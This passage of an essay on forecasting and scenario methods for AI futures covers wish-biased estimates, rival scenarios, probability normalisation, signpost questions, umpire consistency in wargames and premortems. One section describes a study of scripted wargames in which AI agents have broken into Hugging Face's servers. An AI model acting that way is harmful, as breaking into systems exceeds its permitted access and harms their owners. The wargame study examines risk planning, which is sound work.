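| How much they want it (−2 to 2) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
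| Probability | 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The correlation is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, so the average of 15% depends heavily on whom the organiser invited. Like the check that Ecken and colleagues proposed for Delphi panels, the correlation doesn't prove that hope changed anyone's estimate. It also can't reveal a hope that everyone shares equally, because if all five wanted the agreement to the same degree, there would be no correlation to report. No trial seems to have tested whether asking the two questions separately, which adds one question per item, weakens the link between wishes and estimates.

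When a scenario's authors share a hope about the future, there is good reason to get the probabilities from people who didn't write it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Authors could send outside forecasters a definition of each outcome but leave out the story, because reading it might raise their estimates. They could then print the outsiders' probabilities beside their own, so that readers can examine the claims where the two differ widely, such as one the authors put at 50% and the outsiders at 12%.

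The best evidence that outsiders can forecast accurately comes from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock recruited volunteers, trained them and put them in teams. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) report in *A Better Crystal Ball* that the top performers scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. But the tournament didn't compare people with and without a stake in the answer, so it doesn't show that independence makes outsiders accurate. Scoblic and Tetlock also warn that even the best forecasters are hard to tell from random guessers on events three to five years away. And outsiders from the same circles as a scenario's authors may share their hopes.

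### Write a rival that readers can believe

Writing a second scenario can counteract the influence of the first. This practice has the most experimental support, much of it from *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995). In one experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Both had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the material showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students had to explain why a link might exist. All the students then rated the link from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning no link.

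| What the students explained first | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.9 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 |
| Two different relationships, one after the other | 8.2 to 8.9 |

Explaining one relationship moved the students' ratings by about two points in either direction, and explaining a second removed the effect, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. But students who had explained nothing already saw a link that wasn't in the material, and the second explanation only brought the others back to that level. A rival scenario may likewise undo the effect of reading the main one but leave in place any hopes or fears the reader already had.

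The rival scenario also has to be believable, because the method's success in Hirt and Markman's experiments depended on how plausible people found the alternative. An author whose main scenario is a disaster should therefore give the happy ending as much research and space, or ask someone who believes in it to write it, though that could double the work.

Hirt and Markman count two related studies among those in which considering the other side reduced bias. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement*, traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In *Reasons for Confidence*, people wrote down reasons for and against both possible answers to a question before saying how sure they were.

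Training can help too. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that people trained with games designed to reduce bias made better decisions in a later business case, apparently because they looked less for evidence that confirmed their first idea. Tetlock's forecasters had less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or developing scenarios. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this a rare exception, since there is otherwise limited evidence that such training improves decisions.

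None of these trials set out to test whether people can keep their preferences from affecting their estimates. They are better evidence that a method can reduce the influence of a story than that it can reduce the influence of what people want to happen.

### Three endings that add up to 125%

Adding rival scenarios can create a new error, because people who judge each one separately tend to give them more than 100% in total. Suppose that a scenario about AI has three possible endings on 31 December 2030:

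- **Agreement:** the United States and China have both signed a binding limit on AI training.
- **National limits:** there is no such agreement, but at least one of the two has its own legal limit in force.
- **No limits:** there is no agreement and neither country has a limit.

Exactly one of these must be true. An expert considers them on different days and gives them 50%, 40% and 35%. The total is 125%, so at least one figure is too high. The usual repair is to divide each by the total:

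$$\frac{50}{1.25}=40 \qquad \frac{40}{1.25}=32 \qquad \frac{35}{1.25}=28$$

The figures now add up, but rescaling keeps their proportions. The agreement was 1.25 times as likely as national limits before, and it still is. If the expert's hope for an agreement caused the whole excess, the repair goes wrong:

| | Judged separately | Rescaled | Without the hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50% | 40% | 25% |
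| National limits | 40% | 32% | 40% |
| No limits | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| **Total** | **125%** | **100%** | **100%** |

Rescaling leaves the estimate for the agreement 15 points too high and lowers the other two, which were fine. It would be right only if the expert had inflated all three in the same proportion, which can't be determined from the total. An expert who began with 40%, 32% and 28% would have the same bias but pass the check, because those estimates add up to 100%.

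It is better to go back to the expert, show them all three endings together and ask them to divide 100 points among the three, which takes a few minutes. The expert may still favour the agreement, so the result needs comparing with an outside estimate. The Metaculus forecasters' 9% was for an earlier deadline and a slightly different agreement, but anyone who says 40% should be able to explain the gap.

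### Turn the scenario into short-term questions

Nobody can check the scenarios' endings until 2031. Scoblic and Tetlock propose linking each scenario to a cluster of forecasting questions that will resolve much sooner. They think scenarios give too broad a view of the future to act on, and single forecasts too narrow a view.

Each question must pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. The questions should cover different subjects, so that no single event counts for too much. Their likely answers should differ between scenarios, and some questions should have possible answers that would count against the scenario.

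One example was a scenario called "Triumphant China", set in 2050. One question was whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. It didn't, but growth that fast was unlikely in almost any scenario, so analysts learned little from the answer.

A cluster for the AI agreement might contain three signposts. Suppose the chance of the agreement is initially 10%. The other chances are also invented, and each row covers one signpost in isolation.

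| Signpost | Chance if the agreement is coming | Chance if it isn't | Chance of agreement after a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, both governments publicly confirm that they have used their AI incident channel | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| By 31 December 2027, either government lets the other's inspectors into a data centre of at least 100 megawatts | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |
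| By 31 December 2028, both countries have laws in force that make companies report training runs above $10^{27}$ calculations | 70% | 20% | 28% | 4% |

The inspection figure comes from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.53$$

An inspection would be strong evidence for this scenario, while use of the incident channel would be hardly any evidence, because governments might well use it even if they never agreed on limits. A journalist would probably report both as progress.

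To let outsiders score the forecasts, the authors publish the exact wording of each question, the sources that will settle it, and the name of someone outside the project who will rule on unclear cases. Suppose a forecaster enters probabilities of 60%, 10% and 20%, and only the incident channel event, which was given 60%, happens. The Brier scores are 0.32, 0.02 and 0.08, an average of 0.14, compared with 0.50 for someone who always says 50%. Three questions are too few to establish skill, but many clusters would give a useful record. AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* itself, a problem this arrangement would have avoided.

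The score doesn't test the figures in the table's middle columns. An author who wants an agreement could use them to exaggerate how much an inspection would mean, so outsiders should supply them too.

Scoblic and Tetlock point out that forecasts can change before anything happens. If good forecasters raise the chance of an inspection from 5% to 20%, a government has a warning months before the deadline. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turned this idea into a procedure for RAND and Metaculus in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Analysts break scenarios into driving forces and observable signals, and keep the questions whose answers would be most informative. They use the forecasts to update the scenarios, brief policymakers and repeat the cycle. The procedure requires managers, specialists and forecasters for as long as the scenario is in use. The tournament supports the short-term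 forecasting, but the claim that clusters of questions lead to better long-term decisions is so far supported only by argument.

### Change the game and check the umpire

An exercise with one starting situation can't show how much that situation mattered. Predd, Chessen and Smith report that in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response. An organiser could tell half the groups that the advantage is large and the other half that it is small. Varying a second assumption as well, such as whether officials can trace an attack, would make four versions. Running each version five times with a dozen players per run would take 240 people. This is expensive but possible with RAND's two-hour format, whereas organisers of an all-day game would probably have to vary one assumption at a time.

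Repeating the game doesn't help if the same umpire makes the same questionable ruling each time. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much results depend on the umpire. The test used 378 actions from nine scripted games about AI agents that had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each action, a player states the odds of success, the umpire turns them into a target, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the same rolls but changed the umpire. In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and 2 was added to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini, allowed to use its own judgment, set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

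When an AI umpire ruled on the same actions again, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed if it had to start from the rulebook, compared with 14% to 16% if it could judge freely. A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, and checking the total alone would have revealed little.

The effect on each published finding depended on how many rulings it rested on. The finding that new agents take up their predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed each time Epstein ran an umpire a second time. The finding that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190, and it appeared in all nine games under every umpire, except in one game of one repeat run. Epstein therefore asks organisers to publish how many rulings each conclusion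 depends on.

These umpires were AIs, and the project behind the exercise also ran the test. Epstein did not measure which rulings were correct. The results support using clear rules and repeated rulings to get stable outcomes, but a rule that produces stable outcomes can still be wrong. If designers believe that races end badly and build that belief into the dice odds, every umpire who follows the rules will give rulings that reflect it.

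That is the argument for separating the designer from the umpire, though nobody seems to have tested the separation. An outside umpire has to learn the game and may understand it less well than the designer. An audit takes less work: someone who had no part in the design rules again on a sample of moves without seeing the original decisions. Epstein plans an audit of 40 rulings.

Organisers should also publish the rules and the outcome of every run, including the dull ones, because readers would interpret two dramatic games differently if they knew about twenty others. They should name the sponsor and say whether the aim was to explore, teach or persuade. This advice again rests on argument rather than evidence, though Millennium Challenge 2002 shows what can happen without such disclosure. Publication can spoil a scenario for future players and make officials less frank. Organisers can avoid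 most of these problems by leaving out participants' names and waiting until the series is over.

### Imagine that the plan has failed

People who write a plan usually want it to work, and scenario scrutiny lets them imagine that it does. The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, makes them imagine the opposite. Following the steps in Collins, in *The premortem*, the authors of a plan for an AI agreement might do this:

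1. Everyone reads the plan.
2. The leader announces that it is 2033 and the agreement has collapsed.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including any that would normally be impolite.
4. They take turns to read out one reason at a time until the list is complete.
5. The authors use the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out that people in the 1989 study behind this figure gave about 30% more reasons, but the study didn't check whether the reasons were any good.

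Later trials are more informative. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a flu lockdown. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. But when the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, and it was unclear whether the solutions justified the increase. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges who didn't know which method a team had used credited the premortem teams with more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at spotting serious problems that planners had missed in the real case. This is the strongest evidence for the method because the judges rated the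 risks the teams found rather than how the teams felt.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) report four studies with 2,345 people. Those who imagined failing at a prediction or a personal goal became less confident, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. An American team might similarly fill its list of causes with Chinese cheating. The leader could ask everyone for at least one cause that the team controls, though this is untested.

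A premortem is a vivid story about failure, so it may make failure seem more likely than it is. It is good for finding problems, but someone who didn't take part should estimate the probability of failure.

Working backwards from the goal may make a plan's dates more realistic. In the four experiments in *Backward planning*, people who planned a task in reverse order expected it to take longer, and in one experiment their predictions were also less biased. A treaty is much harder to plan than these tasks, but people risk underestimating the time needed for either.

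A plan should also state the probability that anyone will adopt it, separately from the forecast of what it would achieve. Otherwise a hospital or a small country might rely on protection that will probably never come. *AI 2040*'s authors have given such figures. This recommendation, too, rests on argument, and it has a drawback: a low probability can discourage the supporters a plan needs, which makes adoption less likely. Authors can reduce this effect with conditional forecasts, such as 2% if nobody campaigns for the plan and 10% if a major government backs it.

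### Do numbers spoil the story?

Many scenario planners would object that all these labels and figures defeat the purpose of a good scenario, which is to make people consider something they would rather ignore. A reader who sees "4%" at the top has an excuse to keep ignoring it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly advises planners to concentrate on plausible, consequential and challenging scenarios rather than debate precise probabilities, because a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11 deserves a plan even if it is unlikely. It also warns against planning around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures".

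The objection is a good reason to choose carefully when to show people the probabilities. A facilitator can let a group explore the story first and introduce the probabilities when the group starts deciding what to pay for. At that point, even a low probability can support acting on the scenario. If an attack has a 4% chance of costing €10 billion, the expected loss is €400 million. A €20 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected loss by €200 million, ten times its price.

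Some planners also exaggerate how little anyone can know about the future. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic complains that they talk as if "the future is wide open" and unconstrained. Even the RAND report recommends forecasting the effects of different policies and setting measurable triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

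Nobody seems to have measured whether giving people probabilities makes them less imaginative. An organiser could test this by giving thirty workshops the same scenario and counting how many risks each group raises that aren't in the text. Ten workshops would get the probabilities at the start, ten at the end and ten not at all.
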